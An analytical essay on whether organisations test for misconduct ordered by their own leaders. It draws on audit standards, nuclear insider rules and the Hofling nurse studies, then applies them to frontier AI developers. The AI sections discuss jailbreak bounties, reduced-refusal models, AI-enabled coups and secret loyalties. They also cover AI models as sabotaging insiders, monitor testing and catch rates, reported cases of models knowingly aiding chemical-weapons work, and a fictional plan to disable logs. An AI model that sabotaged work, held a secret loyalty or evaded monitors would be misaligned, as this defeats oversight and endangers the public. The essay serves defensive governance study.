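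Unlike the intelligence firm in a TIBER-EU test, an auditor needs no evidence that leaders are likely to be dishonest. The PCAOB tells auditors to keep in mind that fraud is possible, regardless of their past experience with the company or their opinion of its managers' honesty. Kestrel's finance chief has no reason to take offence, because finance chiefs at all other audited banks get the same treatment.

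Both sets of rules require auditors to examine journal entries, accounting estimates and unusual transactions.

A *journal entry* is a record that moves an amount from one account to another. Suppose that on 31 December someone at Kestrel moves exactly €12,000,000 from a rarely used account into income without explanation. This entry would show several warning signs that the PCAOB lists, including a seldom-used account, a date at the end of the period, a missing description and a round number. The PCAOB also lists entries made by someone who doesn't normally make them. The auditor must pick out entries and check the documents behind them, even if the company's controls over entries seem to work. The auditor must also ask the people who prepare the accounts whether they have noticed anything odd, which gives a clerk a chance to mention an order that worried him.

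*Accounting estimates* are leaders' judgments about amounts that nobody knows yet. Kestrel, for example, has to estimate how much money its borrowers will never repay. If last year's estimate was €40 million and the losses came to €60 million, the bank reported too much profit. One bad estimate may be bad luck, so the PCAOB asks auditors to compare the previous year's estimates with what happened and consider whether the errors suggest bias. An estimate that lifted profit just above the target for executives' bonuses would deserve particular attention.

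For *significant unusual transactions*, the auditor has to find out the business purpose of each one. This means reading the paperwork, checking that the right people approved the deal and, if money is owed, assessing whether the other party can pay. The PCAOB's warning signs include a needlessly complicated structure, a deal that the parties reverse soon after year-end, and an undisclosed connection between the company and the other party. Kestrel has such a connection to its consulting firm, which the finance chief secretly owns.

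### What an audit misses

The auditor would probably still miss her €200,000 invoice. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. If Kestrel's auditor sets that threshold at €15 million, the invoice is 75 times too small. It also shows none of the usual warning signs, because the clerk who always enters invoices entered it mid-month in the consulting fees account.

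Larger frauds can get through as well. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and aren't trained to do so expertly, so a forged contract may go unnoticed. Collusion can make fraud even harder to detect, because two employees can give the auditor the same false explanation, and an outside firm that is part of the fraud can confirm a debt that doesn't exist. A properly conducted audit can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. A leader who orders staff to hide a dangerous fault from a regulator may leave nothing in the accounts for an auditor to find, at least until the company is fined.

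The international standard-setter, IAASB, has tried to strengthen auditors' work on fraud with *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025). The standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so many companies will first be audited under it for 2027. It asks auditors to assess risks through a "fraud lens" and to give more information about fraud in their reports on publicly traded companies. Pakistan's accounting institute, ICAP, explains that auditors must use this lens while carrying out the audit as well as while planning it. Ciferi adds that auditors must now step back at the end and evaluate the evidence as a whole. These changes should make auditors more suspicious of what they read, but they will still be reading records of what people have already done.

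The main difference is that an auditor examines past records, while a red team acts in real time and watches the response. The auditor sees how staff behaved when the real finance chief gave a real order, under pressure that testers can't copy. But a refusal leaves no journal entry. If the auditor finds no false invoices at Kestrel, the finance chief may be honest, she may have tried and been refused by the clerk, or she may have succeeded and hidden it well. A red team can see a refusal and find out whether the clerk reported the order.

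Because leaders know an audit is coming, auditors keep its details to themselves. The PCAOB suggests, for example, counting cash or stock at unexpected times and places. Kestrel's audit committee could similarly announce that test orders will come at some point in the next two years, without telling the executives when or which desk will receive them. The finance chief could then no longer avoid the test by behaving well for a few months, as she could in a TIBER-EU test.

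The PCAOB's rule for reporting fraud carries over directly to red-team tests. Auditors report small thefts by junior staff to an appropriate level of management, but they should report any fraud involving senior management straight to the audit committee.

### A nuclear insider "in any position"

American nuclear regulation once went further than any of the financial schemes in describing insiders. The NRC requires nuclear plants to be able to stop the attackers described in its *design basis threat*. For sabotage, the old rule included "an internal threat of an insider, including an employee (in any position)", which covered even the plant manager. For theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon, it also covered a conspiracy between people "in any position" who had access to the site and detailed knowledge of it.

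The NRC removed these words in 2007, when its final rule, *Design Basis Threat*, replaced the phrase about employees with "An internal threat". The NRC explained that the old text described a threat from one individual and that it wanted flexibility in defining the scope. This suggests that the agency was thinking about how many insiders a plant might face, and was not trying to exempt managers. A plant manager is still an internal threat on any ordinary reading. But the NRC also removed the conspiracy clause, and its comparison of the old and new texts gives no separate reason for that.

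The current regulation, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, had the same short wording in July 2026 and doesn't mention anyone's position. More detailed descriptions of the attackers contain classified or protected information, so outsiders can't check whether they mention rank.

The regulation also covers insiders who help an armed attack from outside. Their help may be passive, such as giving the attackers information, or active, such as opening a gate, disabling alarms or joining in the violence. In 2007 the NRC deleted the word "individual" here too, so that a plant might have to plan for several such helpers. In the same document it called insider assistance "a very real and significant threat" and pointed to its rules on background checks and site access. Those checks suit a new guard better than a senior manager, who may have passed them many years ago and has gained authority since.

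### Do the exercises play the insider?

The NRC tests plants with *force-on-force exercises*, in which a mock adversary force attacks a working plant with laser equipment and blank ammunition. The law requires an exercise at least every three years, and it must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable. That threat includes an active insider, so in principle some exercises should include one.

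According to an NRC background paper for its commissioners, inspectors spend a week at the plant touring the site, studying its written defence plan and designing the attack. Members of the US special operations forces help them, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The mock attackers then rehearse for two weeks, during which the plant can object to any part of the scenario it considers unrealistic or beyond what the rules require it to defend against. In the final week, the attackers try to reach a set of equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The exercise counts as ineffective if they destroy or disable all of it.

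None of these public accounts mentions anyone playing an insider, let alone a senior one. The exercises may in effect simulate passive help, because the inspectors learn about the plant's defences before they design the attack, and an informant could tell attackers much the same. Simulating active help would require someone inside the plant to act for the attackers. The scenarios are secret, so the NRC may have included such a person without saying so.

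An exercise could include a senior insider. As the attackers reach the fence, a security manager secretly working with them could radio the guards that the alarm is false and order them back to their posts. The exercise would show whether any guard checks the order with someone else. But a badly run exercise would be dangerous, because a guard who learns to doubt his commander may hesitate in a real attack.

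The NRC's plans make this less likely. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes a scoring method, which the industry would develop, to limit how many features of the design basis threat any one exercise can combine. Planners might then have to choose between including an insider and including explosives or a second attacking team.

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led exercises and have plants run their own while the NRC observes, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The change takes effect after the current three-year cycle ends, which began in January 2026.

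Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, argues that giving plants a larger role in the exercises brings back a conflict of interest. He directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has campaigned on the issue for years. He points to an earlier programme in which the NRC chose the scenarios and provided the attackers. By 1998 it had tested 57 plants, and 27 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He writes that about 5 to 10% of plants now fail each year. The NRC's staff had argued for keeping two exercises in each inspection and for approving any scenario that a plant wrote itself. They accepted that a larger role for plants could raise doubts about independence.

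These figures show that a test can find serious weaknesses even when the people in charge know it is coming, provided the threat comes from outside and someone else chooses the attack. The owners wanted to stop the mock attackers and still often failed. But if the attacker is a dishonest plant manager, advance notice and a say in the scenario both help him. Once plants design their own exercises, testing for a manager who commits sabotage would require managers to propose that scenario themselves.

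The old NRC wording is worth borrowing for a scheme like TIBER-EU. If the ECB's list of attackers included an insider "in any position", an intelligence firm would have to consider more than clerks and administrators. But the wording is probably not enough by itself, because the NRC rule has named insiders for decades and nothing in the public accounts shows that an exercise has tested an order from one.

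### The nurses who obeyed and the nurses who didn't

The American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether hospital nurses would follow an improper order from a doctor. In *An Experimental Study of Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), they describe how a man telephoned a nurse on her ward, gave a false name and said he was a doctor. He told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and promised to sign for it later. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of it in the ward's medicine cabinet, with a label that gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose.

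According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, each nurse had good reasons to refuse. She didn't know the caller, the order came by telephone, the drug was not on the approved list, and the dose was twice the maximum. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses would have given the drug. The researchers explained the deception to each nurse within about half an hour.

The researchers also described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students. Ten of the nurses and all of the students predicted a refusal. The gap between these predictions and how nurses responded to the actual call is a good reason not to rely on a round-table discussion with Kestrel's payments staff. The comparison isn't perfect, since the people who made the predictions didn't get the call, and a written description leaves out the hurry of a working ward.

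Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried to repeat the result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). A doctor ordered nurses to give too much Valium, a sedative. The nurses knew the doctor and could talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's student revision notes, *Hofling et al. (1966)*.

Both groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In the group where 21 of 22 obeyed, a 95% confidence interval for the share who would obey runs from about 77% to almost 100%. In the group where 2 of 18 obeyed, it runs from about 1% to 35%.

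Rank and Jacobson thought the results differed because the nurses in their study knew the drug. A nurse who knows what an overdose of Valium does can give the doctor a reason for refusing that he will find hard to dismiss. Nobody could know what too much Astroten would do. The chance to consult colleagues probably also helped. We can't tell how much each change mattered, because the second study altered several conditions at once and nurses' view of doctors may have changed between the two studies. Hofling's study didn't vary any conditions, so it can't show why the nurses obeyed.

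For a bank, the most useful clue may be how familiar the staff are with a transaction. At Kestrel, an invoice from a consulting firm is like Valium, the familiar drug, because the clerk handles invoices every day and knows what a missing contract can mean. An urgent transfer to settle an unfamiliar kind of trade is closer to Astroten, the unfamiliar one. If Rank and Jacobson were right, a test that uses only ordinary invoices will make the staff look safer than they are, and a dishonest finance chief would do better with a transaction that nobody on the payments desk understands.

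The later result is also encouraging because those nurses refused a doctor they knew, and the clerk would know his finance chief. But a doctor usually has less power over a nurse's career than a finance chief has over a clerk's. Hofling's caller had no power beyond his claimed title, and 21 nurses still obeyed him. He was also an impostor, so the nurses failed partly because they didn't check who was calling.

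Red teams could copy much of the method. The researchers used a fake drug, so a mistake was unlikely to poison anyone, and they told the nurses the truth quickly. At Kestrel, a dummy supplier with an account that the bank controls would serve the same purpose as the bottle of Astroten. Testers could also let some staff consult each other, as Rank and Jacobson did, and compare their results with those of staff who have to decide alone. But a payments desk may have only six clerks, and once one is told about the test, the other five will probably know within hours.

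The ethical cost of deceiving staff carries over too, because the nurses had not consented and some were distressed.

### Checking the records before giving the order

The auditor's method and the hospital method work better together, because testers can interpret the result of a test order only if they know what normally happens. Before testing Kestrel's rule against paying a new supplier without a contract, the audit committee could have an auditor who doesn't report to the finance chief list every exception she granted in the past two years.

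If the list has 120 exceptions, the clerk who pays the test invoice is following the bank's real practice, not the written rule. Kestrel would learn little by testing him, and should first decide whether it means to enforce the rule. If the list has three exceptions, all with good reasons, staff normally follow the rule, and a test order that breaks it will show whether they still do so when a senior person tells them not to. If the only exceptions are for one consulting firm that nobody else has heard of, the committee should put the test aside and call an investigator.

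## Do security tests of frontier AI developers treat their leaders as attackers?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, goes further than any of the financial schemes in treating its leaders as possible attackers. In the July 2026 version of its safety policy, it recommends that once AI can do most of the work of AI research, a developer should limit what even its chief executive can do with its models. But this is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't. Anthropic also doesn't report any test in which a leader was the attacker, either in that policy or in the security chapters of its February 2026 risk report.

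Kestrel's finance chief needed a clerk to pay her invoice. The leader of an AI developer controls *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. These models may be able to do a clerk's work, and they are less likely than a clerk to report misconduct to a hotline.

### Who the attacker is in each kind of test

AI developers use the term "red-teaming" for several activities that have different attackers.

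Testers who red-team a model play members of the public using the product, and try to make it produce something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards is called a *jailbreak*. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on many questions. The hackers receive eight questions about biological harm that Anthropic's filters normally block, and try to get useful answers. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part.

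Tests of a developer's security are closer to CBEST. The attacker wants to steal the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The attacker may be a criminal, a spy or a disloyal employee.

A test of internal misuse would start with someone who works at the company and is authorized to use its models. The testers would then check what harm that person could do with the models, and whether anyone would notice or object.

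| Activity | Attacker | What the attacker must get past | Does a leader fit the role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming a model | A user of the public product | The model's refusals and filters | Poorly, since developers keep versions that rarely refuse |
| Testing the company's security | A thief who wants the weights | Locks on the weights and alarms | Only if the leader wants to take a copy away |
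| Testing internal misuse | Someone who works there | Colleagues, internal rules and monitoring | Yes |

A developer can therefore publish a great deal about red-teaming without having tested anything a dishonest leader would do.

### Why leaders of AI developers are a particular concern

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens when AI surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host introduces Davidson's subject as people using AI to stage a coup, which is different from an AI system seizing power for itself. Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, identifies the most likely plotters as leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, even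 in established democracies.

A plotter normally needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers who will follow the order and civil servants who will carry on working. Any of them may refuse or warn someone. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could weaken this check.

One risk is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader and replaces people who might have refused orders. Another is a *secret loyalty*, where someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If an army or a ministry later relies on that model, the person who planted the loyalty has a hidden agent there. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. This can happen if one company is far ahead of the others, or if only a company's leaders can use its strongest model freely.

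The same reasoning applies to crimes much smaller than a coup. At FTX, Bankman-Fried needed Wang and Singh to change the code, and former deputies later testified against him. A leader who can have an AI system make such a change doesn't need a deputy, who might refuse or later testify.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make their information security strong enough to withstand their own senior executives, which is close to asking for a test with an executive as the attacker. They also recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, have several independent teams red-team whether models follow the rules, audit models for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several independent groups. They recommend that governments set principles for official use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

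### Objections to the coup argument

A sceptic can reply that holding a capital city takes more than brilliant plans and hacking tools. A plotter still needs armed force, and banks and courts that accept the new government. This is a good objection to the idea that a chief executive could soon seize power with a chatbot. It weakens as armies come to rely on drones and robots that take orders from software, which is why the military is so important to the argument.

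Someone who plots to seize power with AI makes both a human coup and an AI takeover more likely. He has to give his AI systems great power, and he can't let many people supervise them without revealing the plot, so he removes people who might have noticed if the systems had goals of their own. This is the reply to another objection, that more human coups might mean fewer AI takeovers because an AI that obeys the people seizing power hasn't taken it for itself.

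The hardest objection is that sharing a very capable model among several groups reduces any one leader's advantage but gives more people a chance to misuse the model or let it be stolen. This dilemma already arises in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

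Keeping such a model inside the company may be the safer choice, and there is no sign that anyone has misused this one. There may also be a commercial reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the relatively low uptake of an earlier model, Fable 5, is a reason to hold back a stronger one. Whatever the motive, people at the company can use a model that nobody outside can buy, which Davidson and colleagues call exclusive access. The case for testing internal controls is therefore strongest for the models that a company withholds for safety.

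### What happens when the order comes from the top

Suppose the chief executive of Larkspur, a fictional AI developer, wants to read the private messages of a senator who is drafting a law on AI. She tells her head of research that she needs a model for a confidential government project. She says the model must not refuse requests about hacking, it needs a large block of computers, and nobody may log what it does.

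Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes safeguards that Larkspur might copy. Most were built to stop thieves or misbehaving models, so they would do little against a dishonest executive.

A dishonest executive wouldn't need a jailbreak, because developers train versions of their models to refuse less. They use these versions to measure the worst a stolen or jailbroken model could do. Anthropic tested one and found almost no overt refusals. The rare exceptions, which were hard to reproduce, involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. Anthropic doesn't generally use these versions for everyday work, but they have to exist somewhere in the company.

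The rule that a second employee must approve access to weights wouldn't stop her either, because at Larkspur both employees work for her. Limits on outgoing data make it slow to copy several terabytes of weights, but she has no reason to copy them because she only has to run the model where it is.

Anthropic also notes that computing power suitable for running models is extremely valuable, and that many of its staff could notice unauthorized use. This is a sensible check on a rogue engineer, but at Larkspur, a colleague who noticed the missing computers would ask about them and learn that the chief executive had approved the project.

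Her instruction to switch off the logs is the riskiest part of the plan. An engineer who gets it knows that something is unusual, just as Kestrel's administrator would. None of Larkspur's technical controls can show whether he will comply, ask for the instruction in writing or tell a director.

### Whom Anthropic counts as an insider

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. The plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included hiring outside red teams to simulate sophisticated attacks, "including insider threat and software supply chain compromise scenarios". Like the CBEST foreword, they mention insiders alongside suppliers without specifying the insiders' seniority. The plans also gave oversight of security to an "Executive Risk Council" sponsored by the company's leaders.

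By May 2025, Anthropic had divided insiders into two groups. A footnote to version 2.2 of its policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model ...". A basic insider has neither kind of access. ASL-3 security had to withstand basic insiders, but sophisticated insiders and those working under pressure from a state were out of scope. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

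Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the biological and chemical danger it was concerned about came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore added little to that danger. Second, the danger from automated research came from AI systems sabotaging the work from inside, which didn't depend on theft.

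Both reasons are fair when the question is who might steal a model. But a leader who uses the model on the developer's own systems to gain power isn't stealing anything and doesn't need thousands of users.

Anthropic's definition is also hard to apply to a chief executive, because it sorts insiders by their access and ignores their authority. If he can request access to the systems that hold the weights, he is a sophisticated insider and out of scope. If he can't, he is a basic insider, like a receptionist, even though he can give orders to people who do have access.

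It is also unclear how far the policy's definition of "insider", given in a footnote, extends beyond the company. Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to other firms, and people have argued online over whether executives at Microsoft, Google or Amazon count as insiders. Some say the word plainly means Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors, so Anthropic's safeguards should hold against a cloud company's executives. Others say the May 2025 change excluded those executives.

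Anthropic's February 2026 risk report excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope. Anthropic wrote that defending against them would need more investment in security than it had achieved so far, though it did have monitoring meant to catch malicious human insiders as well as outside hackers. It also warned that rapid automated research under human control could upset the balance of power within nations as well as between them, although its example was an authoritarian state. It rated this risk very low because its models couldn't yet automate that research, and concluded that the corresponding safeguards were not required.

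The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that a developer at this stage make a strong argument that even "insiders with maximal levels of access" won't get much help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require internal usage rules, with controls or monitoring to stop employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round them.

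The wording addresses most of the criticism of the 2025 definition, because it covers people who use internal tools and people who alter a model without permission, as well as thieves. But it applies only once the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or once AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard doesn't cover the threat from a leader with access to the weights. After that, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against such a leader, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

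At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to have an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. It treats the detailed goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. Such logs could catch Larkspur's chief executive if she couldn't exempt herself and if alerts about her went to someone she doesn't manage. The policy doesn't settle either point.

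In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but 133 million chats by contractors ran without them until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An eleven-month gap in an important safeguard is a good reason to test internal controls, although contractors aren't leaders and the gap isn't evidence that anyone misused a model.

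### RAND's security levels and the other developers

Much of this thinking about attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND that Anthropic listed as guidance in its 2025 policy. RAND defined five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
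| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Insiders are in the middle of this scale, together with criminal gangs. That's reasonable for an employee who wants to steal the weights, since he has a head start but lacks a state's resources. A chief executive is hard to place on it because her advantage comes from her authority rather than from skill or money, and a company could reach level 4 and still have nobody able to refuse her.

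Anthropic appears to recognise that security against outsiders may not stop insiders. For automated research, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 against outsiders, and lists protection against insiders with maximal access as a separate requirement.

The other large developers also focused first on threats from outside users, thieves and the models themselves. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has used RAND's scale to recommend how well to protect models of different capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out safeguards against malicious users, models that pursue the wrong goals, and theft. These safeguards were least designed to stop the chief executive, who had the most authority over them. He or someone he designated made the final decision on releasing a model, which a board committee could review.

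### The AI model as the insider

Developers do test for one insider threat, the AI model itself. They reason that a model that has access to important systems and can act for hours without supervision could leak secrets or sabotage work, much as a disloyal employee could.

In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic considered only harm caused mainly by a model's own actions and left out cases centered on people's intentional harmful acts. It kept the same focus in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it defines sabotage as something an AI model does. The February 2026 assessment looked at what models did largely "without nefarious input from humans", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

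The monitoring follows from this choice of attacker. Anthropic uses a second AI model to supervise its coding assistant. For more than 90% of employees, it checks at least 10% of the assistant's code edits and commands, and each check covers everything the assistant did up to that point. It flags around 10,000 cases a week. Software removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full records.

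Anthropic tested the supervisor by feeding it invented or altered records of a model misbehaving. It caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, all 37 attacks in a simpler set from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 others. It also caught all five real records that staff had altered by hand. This was an early pilot with some small samples, but the method resembles a red-team test, because someone stages attacks and counts how many the defence detects.

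The same supervisor would probably be less useful against Larkspur's chief executive. It looks for assistants that disobey their instructions, and hers would be following them. A small minority of employees have opted out of the monitoring, for example because they work with users' private data. That reason is legitimate, but a dishonest leader could give it too.

A better-behaved model might be a defence if it refused a dishonest leader's orders. Axios reported that in certain tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, both were more open to harmful misuse and knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. A leader's AI models may therefore refuse some improper orders and carry out others, and she can switch to a version trained to refuse less. Government customers can get such versions too. Anthropic makes a model for classified American work that refuses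 fewer requests, and the company said in February 2026 that it didn't monitor how those customers used it. This matters for the coup argument because that argument is as much about heads of state and military officials as about company bosses.

### How far outside scrutiny reaches

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs its scaling policy, give final approval to each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, usually see the report afterward. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky.

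Anthropic has limited its leaders' influence over outside reviewers. The Trust must approve the reviewer, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review. According to thezvi, it had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, and he writes that in the Trust's place he would at least ask for one next time. A full review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

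These reviewers judge a written argument, so they have no reason to ask whether an engineer would switch off a log for his boss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought the argument missed the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. The advice to restrict the chief executive starts at the same threshold, so a company that notices the speed-up late will also restrict its leaders late. Anthropic's current threshold partly deals with this by counting a doubled pace of progress.

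Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they have a choice of recipients. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent requirement for reports about the chief executive, although a separate document on reporting, updated in 2026, adds more channels. Anthropic also shows the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, so many people have a chance to notice a false statement. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures.

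Governments and companies announced further scrutiny in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A voluntary accord signed at the White House that month provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each participating company. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. All three measures could cover leaders, but none guarantees it.

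GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that developers' own safety policies have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. An auditor who checks a company against its own policy will examine the chief executive's access only if the policy covers it. Anthropic's policy covers it only in a recommendation for a later stage, so for now an auditor could find full compliance without looking at any leader's use of the models.

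A board committee has more freedom, because it can ask for the records of the chief executive's own accounts without waiting for a rule. It would be much weaker at a company whose chief executive also controls the board, as Bankman-Fried's position at FTX showed. An evaluator who works in the building has the advantage that an engineer who has just received a strange order could ask about it in person, as long as the evaluator doesn't report to whoever gave the order.

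## What would a red team testing leaders' misuse of frontier models need?

Such a test would need a commissioner whom the leaders can't overrule, a real superior to give an improper order, and a harmless stand-in for anything dangerous. No AI developer is known to have run one, but most of these elements have precedents in other fields. The table separates those from the ones that have only been proposed.

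| Part of the design | Precedent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside management commissions the test | Authorities can require a bank to hold a threat-led test | Commissioning it because a leader is the simulated attacker |
| Directors give consent | Boards approve the scope of TIBER-EU tests | No executive signs, except the one who gives the order |
| An outsider manages the test | The ECB allows an outside control team leader | No senior executive on the control team |
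| Testers assume a leader may be dishonest | Auditors do this at every company | Using the assumption to choose a red team's attacker |
| A real superior gives the order | A doctor whom the nurses knew, in the 1977 hospital study | A senior executive doing it secretly, from a script |
| Harmless stand-ins | The invented drug in the 1966 hospital study | Dummy projects and throwaway models |
| A sealed register of every test | None known | All of it |

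The test would show how far a leader's improper order gets before a person or a system stops it. It wouldn't show whether the real leaders are honest, so a company that advertised a good result as proof of its chief executive's character would be misusing the test.

### A commissioner the leaders can't overrule

Larkspur's chief executive could cancel a test that her head of security had ordered, or refuse to pay for it. The company's independent directors, a regulator or a monitor backed by a court must therefore commission the test.

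Independent directors are the easiest to arrange. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team could audit logging, how staff raise concerns, and the controls on overriding a rule. They expect governance audits to cost little and be less disruptive than audits of the models themselves. Larkspur's directors could add a test of the company's leaders to the audit plan and hire outside specialists to run it. But directors learn most of what they know about the company from the people they would be testing, and some may owe their seats to the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier work on how hard it is to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

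A regulator doesn't owe its position to the chief executive. Under TIBER-EU, an authority can oblige a bank to hold a test where the law provides for it, but no regulator appears to have that power over AI developers yet. Illinois will provide for audits from 2028, but these are very different from a covert test of staff. A regulator also answers to a government, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to plot an AI-enabled coup. An official whom the president can dismiss is badly placed to find out whether a company would secretly work for the president.

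A court-backed monitor has the strongest legal position, because a leader who obstructs the monitor may be defying a judge. But a monitor normally arrives only after a lawsuit or prosecution, serves for a fixed period and can examine only what the court's order covers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that case ended in a settlement, the state could ask for a monitor. But the monitor would probably watch for agents that escape their limits, and a test of the chief executive's authority might fall outside that job.

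The outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies could run the test, but they couldn't easily commission it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and can choose which staff they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

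One of those terms would defeat a test of leaders' misuse. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who had just received a strange order from OpenAI's leaders could hardly raise it with Apollo under that rule. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

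Anthropic has gone further on access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and required that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would suit the testers in a leader test well, but they don't settle who can insist that the test happens.

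For a company with a functioning board, independent directors are probably the best choice, provided someone outside the company holds a copy of the plan and will ask questions if the test never takes place. The funding also needs protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit, and the third requires payment from a source other than the company. Larkspur could approximate this by paying the whole fee to an outside law firm before the testers start, so that no executive can cut it off halfway.

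### Consent when the usual signatory is a subject

The senior manager who would normally sign the rules of engagement may be one of the leaders under test, or may report to one. The company can still consent, because it holds the right to control its systems. At Larkspur, the non-executive directors pass a resolution that lets their committee authorise the test. The resolution names the systems and groups of staff covered and sets an end date. An outside law firm drafts it, because Larkspur's chief lawyer reports to the chief executive. The testers carry a letter with the phone number of a director who will answer at any hour.

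A resolution can't cover everything. If Larkspur rents computers from a cloud company, it needs that company's agreement. Larkspur can't waive its customers' privacy, so the test uses no customer data. It also can't waive its employees' rights under privacy and employment law, and in some countries it may have to consult staff representatives first. Announcing tests to staff in advance, as Kestrel could, doesn't mean they have consented to a particular deception, but it makes the deception less of a surprise.

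A regulator can order a company to hold a test, but testers normally still need the company's permission to enter its systems. A chief executive who controls the board can withhold that permission and accept the penalty. Government contracts might offer some leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in their contracts to buy AI, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. The same contracts could require companies to consent to tests of their leaders. This would reach only companies that want government business, and only if the government wants to know how their leaders would behave.

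### A control team outside the chain of command

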